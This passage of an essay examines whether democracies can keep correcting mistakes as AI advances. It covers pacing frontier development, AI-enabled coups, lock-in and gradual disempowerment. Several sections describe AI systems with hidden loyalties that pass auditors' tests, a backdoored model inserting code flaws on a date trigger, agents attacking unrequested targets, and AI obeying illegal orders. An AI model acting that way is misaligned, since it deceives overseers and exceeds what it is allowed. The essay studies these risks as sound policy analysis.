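Davidson's preferred answer is to build AI into democratic institutions. He gives the example of an arms agreement between Britain and Germany, which might take months to negotiate. Each government would explain its political, military and economic constraints to an AI system, and the systems would work through thousands of possible deals and might produce a good proposal within a day. Human leaders would still make the final decision.

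AI could save governments a great deal of time on drafting and bargaining. Legislative staff could use it to compare a bill with existing law, or to check a company's safety claims against thousands of pages of test results. It would do less to speed up procedures that are slow on purpose. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how the US medicines regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company had announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. An AI system could have read the trial data in an hour, but the notice period also gives outsiders time to prepare objections.

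Governments could safely shorten some of these periods, and it would make sense to work out which ones before a crisis. But people still need time to learn about a decision, argue about it and see how it turns out. If two AI systems negotiate a treaty in a day and ministers sign it the next morning, voters may discover what is wrong with it only after it takes effect. The government would also have to trust systems that probably came from the companies it was trying to regulate.

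### Slowing AI development down

The other way to close the gap is to slow AI down. Amodei (2026) argued for this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was worried by how fast AI had advanced since the summer, as AI increasingly helped to build its successors, and by an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger and would also give the public more time to deliberate; two years would be long enough to guarantee one House election.

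The commitments so far are much smaller. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on Amodei's November follow-up essay, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and will delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks this is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would follow after self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days in total. Waiting 60 to 90 days for each would add 12 to 18 months, which is a serious delay but still less than one House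 term.

Any slowdown also requires a way to measure AI progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies agree on limits for pretraining loss and not cross each one until they can monitor their models well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but he also sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve problems and write code, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became much more capable.

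A rule that slows down one model may barely slow down the company, which can work around it by giving more computing power to other models. There is already some evidence of this. In August, OpenAI tightened security for its Astra models because they might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, it reduced the computing power for Astra's reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, by 59%, but increased the amount for other models enough to offset about 85% of the reduction.

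AI companies currently decide for themselves how much to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei is asking to regulate a race his own company is winning. The accord that technology executives signed at the White House in September relies on voluntary audits and controls. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes this arrangement as companies policing themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding. Until that happens, voters have no direct way to overrule a chief executive who decides that 14 days is long enough.

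A slowdown in democracies alone would also use up their lead, which Anthropic estimated in May at several months. A pause of a year or two would therefore probably need China's agreement. Davidson supports a democratic lead but thinks a coordinated pause may become necessary. He thinks China might accept one because it is behind and could gain a say in how the world governs the most powerful systems. He wants governments to prepare the agreement now, because negotiating it during a crisis would take too long.

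## AI-enabled coups inside a democracy

A slower pace would help a democracy correct its mistakes only while it remained a democracy. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. If they are right, winning the AI race could destroy the checks that were the reason for wanting a democracy to win.

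"AI-Enabled Coups", published in April 2025, is mainly concerned with coups by heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. It assumes AI that surpasses top human experts at strategy, persuasion, public administration, weapons design and hacking, and that can also control robots. According to the paper, many researchers and industry leaders thought this plausible within five or ten years.

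### Why coups are rare in established democracies

Between 1950 and 2010, soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups, mostly in countries that were not mature democracies. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained this pattern using political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so in a crisis most of them join whoever they expect to win. A minority can therefore succeed if everyone else believes it already has the army's support. In a mature democracy, the same tendency to follow expectations protects the government. American officers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so a general who suggested a coup could expect someone to report it.

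Holding on to power also takes cooperation. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with how it ran the country. The army still had its weapons, but it needed other people to make the country work.

Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 people, each independently 90% likely to go along. The chance that nobody refuses is only 12%. If 20 copies of one AI system, also 90% likely to go along, took their places, they would probably all make the same choice, so the plotters' chance would be close to 90%. The same uniformity could help a democracy if the system reliably refused to take part in coups, because every copy would refuse. The plotters' chance therefore depends heavily on whose orders the system puts first.

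### AI workforces loyal to one leader

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call their first risk factor "singular loyalty", meaning the AI systems doing an institution's work obey the person at the top. This would remove the check Aschenbrenner relies on when he mentions generals who refuse illegal orders. There would also be no clerk to leak a memo and no tax official to refuse to audit the president's opponents.

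To stage a coup without the cooperation of soldiers and officials, its leaders would need AI that could do those people's whole jobs. In a ministry that means office work, but in an army it means machines that can move and fight without human soldiers, which is much harder. If the robots still needed human mechanics, the mechanics could refuse to repair them. The whole army wouldn't have to be automated, however, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

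The AI systems would also have to put the leader's orders above the law. Forethought describes how developers could build such systems without anybody planning a coup. During a confrontation with a rival power, an army buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state. In the rush, nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will obey an illegal order.

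A president could even ask for such loyalty openly. Today's weapons do what their operators tell them, and the operators are responsible for staying within the law. Since the president is commander in chief, it might sound reasonable for robots to obey the president in the same way. Davidson told AXRP that a robot army without checks would go against the clear intention of the Constitution, but he wasn't confident that a line-by-line reading would forbid it.

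A plan to give one politician a personal army would alarm officers, judges and newspapers. The three researchers expect this scrutiny, and they don't think AI will be slavishly loyal by default. But they worry that a war or another emergency would weaken the scrutiny, and that warnings about a coup would sound speculative next to a visible foreign threat.

Solving Tegmark's problem of controlling AI wouldn't prevent AI-enabled coups. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that much of the research on controlling AI is meant to produce systems that do what a particular person wants. Davidson added that a president who wrongly believed the army's AI was under control might still use it to stage a coup, and then lose power to the AI.

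### Hidden loyalties

An AI system could also appear to serve the ministry or army that bought it while secretly serving someone else. Davidson and his colleagues think that person would most likely be an executive at the company that built it. Buyers, auditors and legislators examine what a company sells to the state, but they would miss a hidden loyalty, and officials who don't know about a coup can't refuse to take part in it.

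This would require AI that can keep up a pretence through every test, and auditors with worse tools than the developer's. AI would also have to do most of the developer's research, because today hundreds of people work on a leading model and some of them would probably notice. That condition is getting closer as agents take over more of OpenAI's research, though the company still needs its human researchers.

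In a simple demonstration of the idea, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Davidson told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the AI systems of the time weren't clever enough to hide an agenda well, and that testers would probably find it.

An executive who tried this would also face problems that a president wouldn't. Somebody might discover the loyalty years later with a better test. Armies will probably use hundreds of specialised AI systems, and a loyalty hidden in a company's general model might not carry over to them.

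Filan suggested a further deterrent. An executive who has built an AI system that can deceive everyone else ought to wonder whether it is deceiving the executive too. Davidson was only partly persuaded, because he thought the company would have better tests than outsiders and could teach the system to pass the outsiders' tests without teaching it to pass the company's own. But he accepted that a plotter would want to get the system into the army quickly, and that an executive worried about losing control of AI would hesitate to do that.

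Hidden loyalty seems the least certain of the three risk factors because the plotter needs so many technical things to go right. It is also the one democracies are worst prepared for. American institutions took years to discover secret surveillance and usually needed an insider to tell them.

### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

Politicians who try to take over a democracy usually meet opposition from other parties, courts, journalists and businesses. These opponents can resist because they also have clever people and good advice. Exclusive access to the strongest AI could end that rough equality. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson supposes that a developer can run hundreds of millions of copies of an AI as capable as the best humans. A leader who secretly diverted 1% of them would have the equivalent of at least a million brilliant people working on how to gain power.

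The advantage would have to be large, so the best system would need to be far ahead of the next best and available to only a few people. It would also have to be an advantage in politics, which is less certain. Davidson was surprised by a University of Zurich experiment in which AI systems argued with people on Reddit. As he remembered it, they were about as persuasive as the top 1% of human users, but the study may never be published because the experiment broke the forum's rules. He expected AI to take longer to become good at political strategy than at coding or mathematics, where a computer can check the answer at once. A political plan may take years to succeed or fail, and it can't be repeated under the same conditions to find out why.

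He also doubted that exclusive access would be enough by itself, unless the AI could quickly invent overwhelming weapons. A leader would more likely use that access to get loyal systems adopted throughout the government.

Forethought gives three reasons to expect a wide gap between the best AI and the rest. Training costs are rising beyond what most companies can pay. The first company to automate AI research may gain a large lead over its competitors. And a government might merge the leading projects into one, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner predicts and prefers. A single project would leave no rival with the skill to check its systems for hidden loyalties, and the whole government would depend on one supplier. Davidson and his colleagues acknowledge that merging the projects could also reduce racing and make AI harder to steal, so they don't reject the idea in every case.

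A country that tries hard to win the AI race is more likely to create the conditions for a coup at home, which is awkward for supporters of a democratic lead. Fear of falling behind China gives it a reason to put AI into the army before settling whom the AI obeys, and wanting a bigger lead gives it a reason to centralise AI development.

### Sudden and gradual takeovers

A military coup breaks the law at a particular moment, which gives people something definite to refuse. An elected leader can do the same damage over many years by filling the courts with supporters, weakening the legislature and changing the election rules. Davidson calls the end of this process an executive coup, though he admits it's hard to say exactly when one has happened.

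Venezuela is his main example. It had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years when Hugo Chávez won office with a mandate for socialist reform, and over the next 10 to 20 years nearly all the checks on the presidency disappeared. In Hungary in the 2010s, Viktor Orbán's government pressured the media and changed the electoral system.

This route is common. The political scientist José Kaire (2026) cites an estimate by V-Dem, a Sweden-based project that measures democracy, that 41% of the world's people live in countries that are becoming more authoritarian. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) quotes V-Dem's March report, which called the speed at which American democracy was being dismantled "unprecedented in modern history". V-Dem relies heavily on expert judgement, and plenty of Americans would dispute that verdict. The United States also held congressional elections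 on schedule in November. Still, the advocates treat American checks on power as fixed, when there is at least a serious case that those checks were weakening before AI could replace anyone in an important role.

AI would help a leader seize power gradually well before it could replace soldiers. Governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI, a president could have every opponent's taxes and business permits examined, and each investigation might be lawful. Replacing officials with obedient AI would be especially dangerous in bodies that exist to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions. A government that collected most of its revenue from AI companies would also have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, much as oil-rich governments can neglect their taxpayers.

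Davidson sees a longer trend behind this. The Industrial Revolution helped democracy because educated, free populations made countries stronger. If AI does the work, a country could be just as strong without such a population.

The gradual route is more likely in an established democracy because it starts from an office that someone can win legally. It also leaves more time for correction. In Poland, the Law and Justice party spent eight years bringing courts and public broadcasters under its influence, then lost its majority in the 2023 election. Poland still passed Popper's test because enough of the system was independent when voters changed their minds. A leader who used AI to move faster, or to find the most effective restrictions that courts would allow, might not leave voters that chance. If robots loyal to the leader were in service by then, protests after a stolen election would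 achieve much less.

### Davidson's estimate of 10%

Davidson told AXRP that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10%, but called the number "very made up". The episode description for another interview with him, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, gives the same figure for a 30-year period.

He considers it fairly likely that a few companies will develop superintelligence, that the government could take control of it if it tried, and that company leaders will want somewhat more power than they have. He is less sure that somebody will decide to do something outrageous before the world has put safeguards in place, and that it would then work. He gives each of these two steps about 40%, or 16% for both together. The likely steps aren't certain either, so the total is lower. Three of them at 85% each, for example, would bring it to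 about 10%.

While explaining this, Davidson noticed that he might have to count two routes, one through a company and one through a president, and that the total should perhaps be higher. Two independent routes at 10% each would give a combined probability of 19%.

The estimate isn't a measurement, since there are no past cases of AI replacing an army. The history of coups in rich democracies would suggest a risk close to zero if coups still depended on people's cooperation as much as they used to. The estimate is more useful as a comparison, because Davidson gives roughly the same probability to AI itself taking over, a danger that gets far more attention. His figure covers the United States in general, but he and his colleagues think the risk is considerably higher if one project is far ahead of the others. The risk after America had won a decisive lead could therefore be well above 10%.

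### The claim that democracy would survive only by permission

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, the essay behind the online debate about the nuclear comparison, goes much further than Davidson. It predicts that whichever country builds the first artificial superintelligence (ASI), the result will be a global dictatorship in practice, and democracy will survive only if the ruler allows it. In its example, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the system and the head of the programme decides to seize power.

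The essay allows two exceptions. AI might advance slowly and spread widely, so that no new generation could overpower all the existing copies of the previous generation. Or the superintelligence might protect democracy and refuse orders to abolish it. The second exception would itself limit error correction, because developers would have to build a system that nobody could alter on this point, and any mistake in its design would be permanent too.

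One reply is that the essay assumes a single winner. Dozens of serious developers are competing in several rival countries, and a commenter on the essay thought this was more likely to produce a messy balance than a monopoly. That describes 2026 well and is a good reason to doubt the word "default". But it assumes that no country will gain a decisive lead. If one country can overpower every rival, foreign developers can no longer check it. Rival companies inside that country could still check one another, unless the government had merged them to win.

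A government might also take over a dangerous project. This would stop the DARPA official or an ambitious chief executive, provided the government found out before their lead became decisive. After that, intervention would by definition be too late. But the takeover would put the superintelligence under the president, who is also on Davidson's list. The essay predicts that the government would seize a private company's system on the pretext of national security.

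The commenter's point that overwhelming force failed to give America control of Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq holds up better, and Ghana's experience suggests that force can fail to give control at home too. A decisive lead over rivals doesn't automatically include the ability to run power stations, hospitals and food supplies without the population. The commenter thought that AI powerful enough to do without people was 5 to 15 years away, so people might keep some bargaining power for several years after the lead became decisive. They would lose most of it once robots did the physical work.

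Much the same is true of insiders. The commenter argues that power grabs within institutions usually provoke whistleblowing and sabotage, and that the DARPA official would need unrealistically loyal staff. Resistance by staff is probably the best protection available now, because any plan to replace them has to begin while they are still there. But it fails if the official can wait until AI does the staff's jobs.

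If the lead is decisive, foreign competition and late government action won't help. Popular resistance and defections by insiders can still work, but only while the ruler needs people. The essay is right about a world in which one person controls AI that has beaten every rival and replaced nearly everyone. But it overstates the case that this will happen by default, because both conditions must be met and people could intervene at many points before then. *Liberalism Forever* argues more broadly that such warnings underestimate liberal institutions.

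### How much of the asymmetry remains

The difference between the two winners disappears after a successful coup. An American dictator with a decisive lead and a loyal AI workforce would be as hard to remove as a Chinese one, and no foreign country could help. The remaining difference is how likely each country is to end up with such a dictator.

That difference still looks large. Davidson thinks China and Russia run a very high risk of an executive coup because their leaders have already completed at least half of the process. An American president would have to get past courts, Congress, state governments, voters and a professional army, most of which still work. Davidson also points out that China's leaders depend on others. Many soldiers would refuse a truly terrible order, and the thousand or so people just below the top would lose their power if one man no longer needed them. But these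 soldiers and officials have fewer ways to organise against a leader than Americans do, and nobody outside the party can vote him out.

The earlier example, which used invented numbers to weigh the race against the risk of losing control of AI, can be extended to include coups. If racing raised the democracies' chance of winning from 50% to 80%, it was worth cutting the chance of anybody keeping control by up to three eighths. Now suppose that a winning democracy has a 10% chance of a coup whether or not it raced, and that a coup is as bad as an autocratic victory, which scored 0. The limit stays at three eighths, because the coup risk reduces the value of winning by the same proportion in both cases. But if racing raises the coup risk from 10% to 30%, through hurried automation of the army or a single national project, the limit falls to about one fifth. A supporter of the race can therefore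 accept that America might have a coup and still want it to win, but the argument for racing is much weaker if the race itself makes a coup likely.

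## Whether AI would freeze any government's values, and the liberal reply

A democracy might lose the ability to correct itself even if nobody in it attempts a coup. AGI might let any sufficiently powerful government preserve its current values for as long as it liked. Or a government that relied on AI might gradually stop needing its citizens, and so stop listening to them, even while elections continued. In *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib reply that markets and elections have kept societies from similar predicted disasters before.

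### How AGI could preserve a set of goals

In *AGI and Lock-in*, an October 2022 paper listed on Forethought's website, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to keep an institution pursuing the same goals for millions of years. They don't predict that anyone will do this.

Such an institution would need a record of its goals that neither decays nor becomes ambiguous. Written constitutions last for centuries, but judges disagree about how to apply them to cases their drafters never imagined. An AI system that understood the goals in detail could apply them to new cases, and engineers could store exact copies of it. Hardware faults can corrupt a copy, so the institution would keep several, compare them regularly and restore any that differed from the majority. Suppose a given passage in any one copy has a 1% chance of corruption between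 checks. Faults would corrupt that passage in most of the copies about once in 3,400 checks with three copies, and about once in 80 million checks with nine.

The institution would also need loyal staff. Human institutions drift partly because officials retire and their successors have different views. AI staff wouldn't age, and the institution could test them against the stored original and replace any that had changed. This assumes that developers learn to give AI systems goals reliably, which they can't yet do. Finally, the institution must be safe from overthrow, so the paper assumes that the institution has "uncontested military and economic dominance".

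All of this applies however the institution came to power. An elected government could use the same technology to preserve the values of that year's voters, and its leaders might sincerely believe they were protecting democracy. Advocates of a democratic lead can still argue that a democracy is less likely to choose lock-in, since a large part of the country usually dislikes the current government's values. But this argument is about what the winner would choose, and it is weaker than the claim that a democratic winner's mistakes would stay fixable.

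### A state that no longer needs its citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of their government without anybody choosing that outcome. Citizens influence a state explicitly by voting, and implicitly because it can't function without their work. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate the implicit influence because nobody has seen a society without it.

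Governments need people's taxes, which gives them a reason to keep the population healthy, educated and productive. They also need police, soldiers, judges and officials, who can use their own judgement about orders and laws. AI could take over all of this work, and governments would be under pressure to let it, because a country that kept human soldiers and administrators might fall behind its rivals.

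At first the results might look good, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. People would still vote, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and what the existing laws meant. In the worst case, the state would come to treat its citizens as an inconvenience.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this government to a rentier state, one that lives off income its population does little to produce. The usual example is an oil monarchy in the Gulf. Its rulers sell oil abroad, use the money to keep the army and powerful families loyal, and collect little tax. Citizens who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government, and the rulers have less reason to offer them one.

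The obvious response to mass unemployment would be to tax AI and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people fed, but they argue that it would also give the government economic power over citizens, who would depend on it for income and no longer have any economic leverage over it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. Politics might well interrupt that progress. If AI destroyed millions of jobs within a few years, voters would notice while the state still needed many of them. But a crisis can also destroy a democracy. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* notes that just over 30% of German workers were unemployed in 1933, the year Hitler took power. It also notes that trust in political institutions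 fell in Portugal, Greece and Spain as unemployment rose after the eurozone crisis, though all three are still democracies.

### Voters who only need to notice failure

A common complaint about democracy is that most voters know little about policy. One vote hardly ever decides an election, so studying the issues isn't worth the time. Goldstein and Salib reply that voters only need to notice when things are going badly and vote the government out, even if they don't know which policy is best. Democracies can also change the rules they use to make decisions, for example by amending the constitution or adopting a new voting system.

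They argue that AI makes this ability more valuable. The future could go in many more directions than before, so governments will make more mistakes. Without elections, bad policies could also last longer, for instance if new medicine extended a dictator's life. These two effects multiply. In an invented example, a government that gets one big decision in ten wrong, with each mistake lasting five years, loses an average of half a year per decision. If it gets half of them wrong and each mistake lasts 50 years, the average loss is 25 years.

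But the technology that makes entrenchment easier would help an elected leader too, so correction would become harder to preserve as it became more necessary.

Voters might also not notice their own gradual loss of power. Indian voters punished governments for famine but not for chronic hunger, and a loss of power would be even harder to see if incomes and services were improving. People who judge a government only by results might keep re-electing one that was reducing its need for them. By the time the results got worse, they might have little power left to do anything about it.

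### Why leaders with many supporters buy public goods

Goldstein and Salib also argue that elected leaders would still have a selfish reason to look after the public. They take this from selectorate theory. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, is an early statement of the theory. The selectorate, S, is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a simple majority election, W is just over half of S. In a one-party state that holds sham elections, S may include millions of people while W is a few hundred generals and officials.

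Imagine a country of a million people, all of them voters, whose leader has $1 billion to spend. A clean water system would take the whole budget and be worth $5,000 to each person. A dictator who needs only 1,000 supporters can give each of them $1 million instead, so the country gets no water system. An elected leader who needs 500,001 voters could give each of them only about $2,000, so the water system wins more support. If a leader needed 200,000 supporters, the two options would be worth the same to each of them, $5,000.

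In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008) write the leader's costs as *pg* + *Wz*, where *g* is the amount of public goods, *p* is their price, *W* is the size of the coalition, and *z* is the amount of private goods each supporter receives. The size of the coalition therefore acts as the price of private goods. They assume that a supporter values these goods at √*g* + √*z*, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. A leader with a fixed budget pleases supporters most by spending a share *W*/(*W* + *p*) of it on public goods. If *p* is 1,000, that share is 9% for a coalition of 100 and 91% for a coalition of 10,000.

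A small coalition is also easier to keep loyal. A supporter who helps a rival into office has a *W*/*S* chance of a place in the rival's lasting coalition. In the water example, that chance is one in 1,000 for the dictator's supporters and about one in two for the elected leader's. Dictators can therefore spend less on their supporters and keep more for themselves. On average, democratic leaders stay in office only about half as long as autocrats.

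Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why AI would change any of this, but Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model contains one. In the model, public goods also raise tax revenue, because healthy, informed and free citizens produce more, so even a dictator has some incentive to provide schools and let people exchange information. If AI did nearly all the work, that incentive would mostly disappear.

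The model also includes "free resources", meaning revenue such as oil income or foreign aid that doesn't depend on citizens' work. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that plentiful free resources give leaders "huge incentives" to shrink the coalition they depend on. In their tests, governments that had such revenue and faced a threat of revolution tended to restrict freedoms and become more authoritarian, while governments without it tended to become more democratic. The theory predicts the harmful effect only where the coalition is already small. Selectorate theory therefore gives some support to both sides, because it suggests that a working democracy could stay democratic with AI revenue, but that this revenue would greatly increase what a leader could gain by shrinking the coalition.

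### Would AI revenue work like oil?

Goldstein and Salib think the comparison with oil states is mistaken. The economist Hazem Beblawi, whose work Kulveit and colleagues cite, defined a rentier state as one that gets its money mainly from abroad and needs few citizens to collect it. Under this definition, domestic income doesn't make a country a rentier state, however large that income is. A government that taxed domestic AI companies would depend on their owners, who could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production, much as workers can strike today.

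This reply depends on millions of people owning the AI, so that the government still has to keep them content. If only a few people own it, the government has to please those few, and the other citizens gain nothing from their ability to refuse. Goldstein and Salib answer that redistribution would spread ownership. They add that even if one company owned all the AI, voters could easily elect a government that would confiscate or heavily tax it, because its owners would have so few votes.

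Confiscation would weaken their contrast with oil states, though, because the government would own the source of most of the country's income, just as the Gulf monarchies own their oil. A company with the best AI might also be too strong for the government to confiscate. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* warns that AGI could make states despotic by strengthening surveillance and control, or weaken them relative to private groups that have AGI.

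Goldstein and Salib's best example is Norway, which has a great deal of partly nationalised oil and a government that still responds to voters. Wiens, Poast and Clark's *The Political Resource Curse* provides broader evidence, using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 to estimate how dependence on oil and other natural resources affected a country's chance of being a democracy the following year. Dependence made autocracies less likely to become democratic. For a country like Saudi Arabia, a lasting 10% increase in dependence cut the estimated chance of being a democracy ten years later by about 55%. The paper found no appreciable effect in countries that were already democracies.

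Their explanation is that countries such as Norway, Canada and Britain had institutions to control their leaders before the oil money arrived. The United States would have its institutions before the AI money arrived. Some researchers doubt that oil has any political effect even in autocracies. Andersen and Ross dispute one such study, by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo. Ross's *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. Neither position suggests that oil generally destroys established democracies, although Venezuela had both oil and 40 years of democracy before Chávez.

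This is the best evidence that a democracy could survive on AI revenue, but it is limited. All the countries that Wiens and colleagues class as highly dependent on resources were autocracies, so the data provide little evidence about a democracy that gets most of its income from resources. Oil can also replace only a government's tax revenue, while AI could replace its workforce as well. Norway's government still needs Norwegians to teach, collect taxes and serve in the army.

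### What has kept democracies going

Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial capitalism but wrongly predicted its collapse. Democracies responded with the welfare state, and wages rose. But nineteenth-century workers had power because factories and armies needed them, so the comparison depends on workers keeping the power that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove.

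Research on the history of democracy gives some support to that worry. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews explanations of why elites agreed to share power. One is that rulers needed large armies of willing citizens, and most European countries passed universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars. Another is that industry needed educated workers. A third is that growing equality made democracy less frightening to the rich, because a smaller gap between rich and poor meant less pressure for redistribution. Automation could reverse all three conditions.

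A condition that helped create democracy may not be necessary to preserve it. Britain and the United States no longer rely on conscripts, and both still hold elections. Von Knebel nevertheless expects automation to weaken democracies, and cites a study in which only about a fifth of democracies that began to turn authoritarian avoided complete breakdown. The true share may be higher, since researchers are more likely to record a decline that went far than one that voters stopped early.

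Wealth may help too. *Extreme power concentration*, a forum post, points out that rich countries are much more likely to have stable democracies, and AI could make countries far richer. But past growth also gave people more skills and bargaining power. If AI brought wealth without the bargaining power, the pattern might not hold.

People might also keep their jobs. Goldstein and Salib note that customers may prefer to get some services from people, and that people could earn high wages doing work that AI was too busy to do. This would preserve citizens' power for longer, though the effect could reverse if AI and people competed for the same scarce energy or land.

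### Who the AI obeys after an election

Goldstein and Salib's reply depends at every step on elections still binding whoever controls the AI. Voters can dismiss a bad government only if it has to leave office, the winning coalition stays large only if the leader needs votes, and voters can take over an AI company only if the company can't stop them.

Zershaaneh Qureshi's introduction to a 2026 interview with Rose Hadshar, one of the Forethought researchers who wrote about coups, describes how this assumption could fail. Elections, laws and the threat of strikes would still exist, but they would have little effect on an elite that could carry out even the largest projects without human workers. In terms of selectorate theory, the selectorate (S) would still include every voter, but the winning coalition (W) would have shrunk to the few people who control the machines.

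Goldstein and Salib consider whether leaders might stop fearing the public. They use a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which the rich give the poor the vote to avoid a revolution. The poor wouldn't trust a promise of higher welfare payments, because the rich could break it once the danger had passed, but the right to vote is hard to take back. If AI made revolution impossible, the rich would lose this reason to share power. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology might also give ordinary people more powerful weapons. They add that AI systems with their own goals might come into conflict with leaders and want redistribution for themselves.

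These are weak protections. A world where ordinary people can threaten their government with terrible weapons has serious problems of its own, and AI systems that bargained with a ruler might win concessions only for AI systems.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the ability to change those goals later and a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting. For voters to have this kind of control over a government's AI, they would need to know what it was doing and have a real alternative to vote for, and their choice would have to change what the AI did next.

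A handover of power would be the clearest test of whether voters can still correct mistakes. Suppose a president loses an election and tells the AI systems that run the army, the police and the tax office to keep obeying the old government. If those systems switch to the winner on inauguration day, voters can correct mistakes even if none of them has a job, but if the systems obey the loser, the election has changed nothing. A state that no longer needs its citizens could still answer to them, but only if someone had settled whom the AI obeys while people still had the power to insist on it.

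### Could any government become dominant?

Goldstein and Salib mainly object that *AGI and Lock-in* says too little about where its dominant institution would come from. No institution has ever had uncontested military and economic dominance over the whole world. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights all exist partly to prevent such dominance. The 2022 paper suggests that most of the world's powers might agree to create such an institution, perhaps as a bargain in which each group got some of what it wanted. Goldstein and Salib doubt that they would, because contracts and laws already let people make binding promises without making them permanent.

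This objection is strong if power stays divided among several countries. But a decisive lead would come close to the dominance that Goldstein and Salib consider unlikely, so advocates of such a lead can't also rely on the absence of a dominant power to prevent lock-in. The liberal reply is therefore a better argument for keeping power divided than for seeking a decisive lead.

Even divided power could become permanent. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a possible future in which people have settled other star systems and defence is always easier than attack. Each power could then keep its share indefinitely, and better predictions would make it less likely to lose that share by mistake.

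Goldstein and Salib also question whether frozen values would do much harm. Markets can satisfy people's preferences even when those people are selfish, so they think a world of fixed values could still be a good one. They acknowledge that this depends on measuring welfare by what people want. It also depends on who takes part in the market. The American slave trade satisfied buyers and sellers, and if their values had been frozen in 1800, no gain in efficiency would have made up for the harm. Aschenbrenner defends democracy because nobody yet knows the right values, so he has more reason than Goldstein and Salib to worry about freezing the present ones.

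### Making democracy permanent

Building AI systems that protect elections from everyone, including future majorities, would be one answer to all these dangers, but it would itself be a lock-in. Such systems could enforce Popper's principle that no majority may abandon the rule of law.

A guard that protected only the procedure for choosing governments would let voters change every policy, but it would still freeze the values contained in the procedure. In 1800, most Americans who thought about democracy had in mind a country where women and enslaved people couldn't vote, and a perfect guard built to their specifications would have preserved that exclusion.

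AI voters could pose a similar problem. Goldstein and Salib point out that if every AI system had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could buy elections. At $100 per AI voter, for example, about $16 billion would buy as many votes as Americans cast in the 2024 presidential election. They suggest limiting the share of votes that AI systems can have, restricting how fast they reproduce, or requiring developers to give new ones varied political views or basic liberal values. They think the constitution would have to protect many of these rules from ordinary majorities.

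That would be reasonable as long as people could still amend the constitution. If an unalterable AI system enforced a limit on AI votes, and people later concluded that AI systems had interests as important as their own, nobody could correct the injustice. The American constitution protected an injustice in a similar way, though only until 1808, by prohibiting any amendment before then that would let Congress ban the import of slaves.

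Voters could be required to renew an AI built to guard democracy every ten years, with a large majority needed to change its instructions. But each renewal would give a would-be dictator an opportunity to take over. If the chance of a successful takeover were 1% each time, democracy would have only a 37% chance of surviving 100 renewals, or a thousand years. A permanent guard would avoid that risk but preserve any mistake in its design indefinitely. The renewable version is the better choice at the start, because the first people to write such rules will have no experience of living under them.

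## Two disputes of 2026 over who controls American AI

American courts faced the question of whom a government's AI should obey in March 2026, long before AI could replace an army or a civil service. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, which refused to lift two limits on how the armed forces could use its AI model, Claude. In June the government also began intervening in which new models American companies could release. These disputes test the advocates' claim in the country they want to lead in AI, under an elected government that still faces courts, newspapers and voters.

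### How a contract dispute became a blacklisting

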